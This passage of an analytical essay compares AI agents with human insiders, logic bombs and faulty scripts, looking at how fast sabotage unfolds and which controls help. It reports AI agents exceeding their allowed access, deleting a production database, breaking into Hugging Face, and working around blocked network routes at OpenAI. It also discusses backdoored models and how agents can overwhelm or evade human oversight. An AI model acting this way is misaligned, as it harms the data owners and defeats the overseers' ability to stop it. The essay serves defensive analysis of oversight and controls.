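*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) emphasises pace, citing an intrusion documented by the security company CrowdStrike that spread from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. No procedure that requires a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act can work in that time, which the paper calls an "architectural impossibility". The paper is about AI agents, but its argument would apply equally to a 27-second script. It also cites a survey in which organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in their governance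 of AI agents while actively monitoring only 47.1 per cent of them. If nobody is monitoring an agent, people may not notice a problem until it has caused damage, even if the agent works slowly.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) treats AI models with privileged access as insiders. It calls the potential risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Its main concern is that government insider programmes, which mostly refer to "a person", do not cover software. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) also proposes one scheme for human and AI insiders, classifying them by intent, outside influence, concealment, timing and access. But it suggests that AI insiders could be faster, cheaper and more effective than human ones.

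*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that an agent's work differs in being a stream of small actions. Each action may look harmless, and there may be no obvious moment for a person to decide whether the agent should continue. A mass deletion has such a moment just before it starts, so the weeks of small steps that led the agents to Hugging Face are a better example of this problem.

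### The claim that automation is the dividing line

None of these writers argues that automated execution is what removes the time to intervene, whether a person or an AI starts it. The following argument for that claim is reconstructed from the cases.

1. People can stop an attack partway only if they detect it and react before it finishes.
2. When people face a failure they have not seen before, detecting it and reacting takes them many minutes and often hours.
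3. Code that runs with no human decision between steps can finish in seconds or minutes, whoever started it and for whatever reason.
4. Therefore automated execution can remove the time to intervene during an attack, and an AI agent that carries out the same steps removes no more of that time than a person's script does.

The evidence for the second premise is good. Staff at UBS needed about half an hour to see that they had a single problem, and those at Atlassian needed 75 minutes to connect customers' complaints with a script. Better monitoring helps less than one might hope. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, nearly nine-tenths of the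 total delay.

Accidents are the best evidence for the third premise because they rule out other explanations. The only thing the failures at Knight, Atlassian and CrowdStrike shared with the logic bombs was code that acted on many things without waiting for a person. The AI cases also support the premise. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds because of the hosting company's system. Judging by their recovered actions, the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face worked more slowly than Atlassian's script.

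The conclusion covers only the time between the first damage and the last. The four objections to it are either that this is the wrong period to look at or that an AI agent changes something other than speed.

### Logic bombs leave time before the damage

A logic bomb can run as fast as any other script, but Fannie Mae found Makwana's 94 days before it was set to run. There was still time to intervene, but automation had moved it to when the bomb was being prepared or lying dormant. An employer that wants to prevent the damage has little reason to mind if its chance comes before the attack instead of during it.

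A defender of the claim can reply that an insider with a live script does not have to give anyone those weeks to intervene. Ramesh ran his code at Cisco without planting anything there first. Time before the damage also helps only if someone looks, and the companies that found their logic bombs in time owed much to luck. The objection still refutes the claim that automation leaves no time at all, but not the claim that it removes the time to intervene once the code is running.

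AI could bring dormancy back in a form that is harder to inspect. Martin and Mercer's examples of AI insiders include experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave differently from a certain date, and later training did not fully remove the deception. Such a model has a trigger, but it has no malicious instructions written out beneath a page of blank lines. Scharre had already described the inside of a neural network, the kind of program behind these models, as a "black box" even to its designers. A nightly comparison of files would show that someone had replaced the model, but not what the new one would do in three months.

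### Agents can change their plans

A script stops or fails when it meets an obstacle its author did not plan for. Scharre called this brittleness and considered it a danger, because brittle systems cannot use common sense in new situations. But brittleness also protects defenders. If a script had met the failed login at PocketOS, it would have stopped or failed there.

In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) argues from the Hugging Face break-in that traditional controls are not enough for software that holds legitimate credentials and improvises. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why approving an agent in advance is harder than approving a script. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand. Someone has to judge the agent's actions while it runs, which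 moves the check back to the period when people are slowest compared with the machine.

Adaptation can also lengthen reaction time. Suppose each attempted fix takes R hours and has a probability q of holding. If the attempts are independent, the average time until a fix holds is R/q hours. If each attempt takes two and a half hours and has a one in two chance of holding, the average is five hours. People also get fixes wrong against programs that cannot adapt, as Knight's staff did. But once Rodriguez had found the right fix at UBS, the logic bomb could not work around it, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way around when the company closed their route to the internet.

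Some of this is consistent with the claim. Adaptation is not unique to AI, since a person at a keyboard also adapts, and Makwana had anticipated several obstacles in his script. Adaptation may not matter at all for a single deletion, which leaves no time for anyone to put an obstacle in the way. But a person has to read the error, think and type, and can follow only a few leads at once. An agent can adapt without waiting for its owner, and hundreds of agents can try different routes at the same time. Agents therefore differ from scripts in more than speed of execution.

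*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) goes further and warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work against agents. The record so far only partly supports this. Blocking a route failed at OpenAI, but cancelling the stolen credentials worked at Hugging Face, since the ability to replan helps an agent much less once it has lost its access.

### People are few and agents can be copied

Few people hold privileged access, and most of them never attack their employers. Sabotage can send them to prison, and court records of sabotage include only the people whom that threat did not deter. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, and a company can start as many copies as its computers can run. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues.

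One reply is that the number of agents affects how often attacks happen, not how long each one lasts. Each agent may also attack less often than a human insider would. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems do not take out grievances against their managers, and revenge played a part in most of the sabotage in the 2005 CERT study. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no grievance either, so this is only limited reassurance.

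The reply also leaves out the people who have to respond. In their report on handoff, the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, the review would take 100 weeks. They accept that reviewers would work faster in an emergency, but a large enough group of agents could still lengthen the reaction time by giving people too much to read. An insider working alone would struggle to create that much reading by hand.

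Copies also weaken the assumption behind second-person approval that two people are unlikely to share the same bad intention. Suppose, with invented figures, that one programmer in 10,000 would plant a logic bomb. If the author and the reviewer are independent, both would be saboteurs in one pair in 100 million. If both are copies of one AI model, and one model in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it plant such code and approve it, the pair fails one time in 10,000, as often as a single copy.

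The risk from AI insiders can be distinguished from the human kind, contrary to what Pistillo, Stix and colleagues maintain. One agent with one login may resemble one employee, but a thousand copies of that agent are unlike a thousand employees, who have separate motives and might report each other.

### Access and backups may matter more than speed

Speed was a poor guide to how much data was permanently lost in these cases. Cornish destroyed most of Shionogi's American systems, apparently by hand, while Atlassian's much faster script caused little lasting loss because the company had backups. Omega had no backups, so its loss was permanent.

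In the formula for damage potential, once an attacker is fast enough to reach everything before anyone responds, the loss depends on M, the number of things within reach. Halving M then halves the loss, but halving the attacker's speed may not reduce it at all. The formula leaves out backups, which determine how much of the loss is permanent.

Speed does matter below that threshold, as in the earlier invented example of 1,000 servers deleted by hand. Broad access is much less dangerous when the person who has it must use it slowly. An employer who had unknowingly relied on that protection would see no change in anyone's access rights when a script removed it.

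The objection is therefore right about the total harm, even though the claim is right about the chance to interrupt it. The objection is also more useful to an employer deciding what to fix first, because a company can reduce access and store backups elsewhere but can do little to help staff understand an unfamiliar failure in nine seconds.

### Five kinds of incident compared

| | Preparation | Execution | Adaptation | Last point at which a person could step in |
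|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual insider | None to several weeks | Minutes to hours | Minutes, by one person | During the attack, while there is something left to save |
| Logic bomb | An afternoon to several months, then days or months of dormancy | Probably seconds to hours | None beyond what the insider wrote in advance | Before the trigger, with enough time to remove the code |
| Live script | Minutes to weeks | Seconds or minutes if it works on many machines at once, otherwise longer | None unless the insider watches and rewrites it | Usually before the insider starts it |
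| Faulty update | Days or weeks of ordinary work | Minutes to an hour or so | None | Before the update reaches most machines |
| AI agent | Seconds to days | Seconds for one deletion, days for a long break-in | Seconds to hours, without a person | Before the agent has the access it needs for the harmful step |

These ranges come from a small number of cases, and the row for AI agents is based mostly on PocketOS and Hugging Face. Preparation and execution overlap for an agent, which may still be looking for credentials after the attack has begun. In a long break-in, this gives defenders several chances to intervene. At PocketOS, defenders probably had only one chance, when the agent found the second credential, and nobody was watching for that.

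### Which controls help in which cases

Approval by a second person works best against logic bombs, because the code has to be in place before it runs, which lets a reviewer read it first. It also works for software updates if the reviewer checks the right thing. Atlassian's reviewers approved a script without checking what the numbers on its list referred to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, and the authority and means to intervene.

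Approval stops a manual insider or a live script only if the system itself blocks deletions until a second person agrees. For AI agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a confirmation before each high-impact action. To limit delays, the system would trace which of the agent's planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval and let the agent continue with the others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people set the stopping conditions in advance, so that the agent hands over to a person when, for example, its uncertainty exceeds a set level.

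Someone who must approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. An employer could test its change control the same way, with a harmless imitation of a logic bomb. The results would probably overstate reviewers' usual vigilance a little, since people who suspect a test pay more attention.

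Limiting access helps against manual insiders, live scripts and AI agents because it reduces what they can reach. It also helps against a logic bomb, unless the insider can plant it under a more powerful account. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their jobs give them, and agents have done the same. A limit on an agent therefore has to cover every credential the agent might find, including those in old files. Limiting access does little against a faulty update, because the update system has to reach every machine. Releasing the update to a small group first serves the same purpose, but CrowdStrike had not done this.

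A deletion delay restores the time to intervene that automation removes. The system accepts the instruction and hides the data, but keeps it for a fixed period in which anyone with the right authority can cancel. If the hosting company had held PocketOS's database for 24 hours, the deletion would have taken 24 hours and nine seconds to become final. Even a response as slow as the one in the OpenAI incident, which took two hours and 48 minutes, would have been in time. At NCS, the team did not look until Monday, so saving a server deleted early on Saturday 18 March would have required a delay of about 72 hours.

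*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a general rule for what may happen at machine speed. An accountable person defines in advance which actions the organisation can reverse in an acceptable time. The machine may take those at once, and people check them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first or is unavailable to the machine. A deletion delay makes deletions reversible, so the machine could then start them without waiting for approval. The same rule would let an automatic defence cut off a suspicious account in milliseconds, since someone can restore it later if the suspicion was wrong.

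A delay on deletions works only if the deletion goes through the system that enforces the delay. Makwana's script would have overwritten the disks from inside each server, so a delay in a management console would not have stopped it. A delay would not have stopped Knight's trades or CrowdStrike's crashes either, because neither involved deleting anything. A delay also gives no protection if the insider can shorten it to zero.

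Offline backups protect against deletion by any of the five, at any speed, because the attacker cannot reach them over the network. They are the only one of these controls that still helps after everything else has failed. The older the backup, the more data is lost. PocketOS would have lost three months of data if the hosting company had not recovered it. Technicians also have to search a backup for logic bombs before they restore it.

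Even a perfect backup leaves some harm untouched. It cannot cancel Knight's trades or make stolen credentials secret again.
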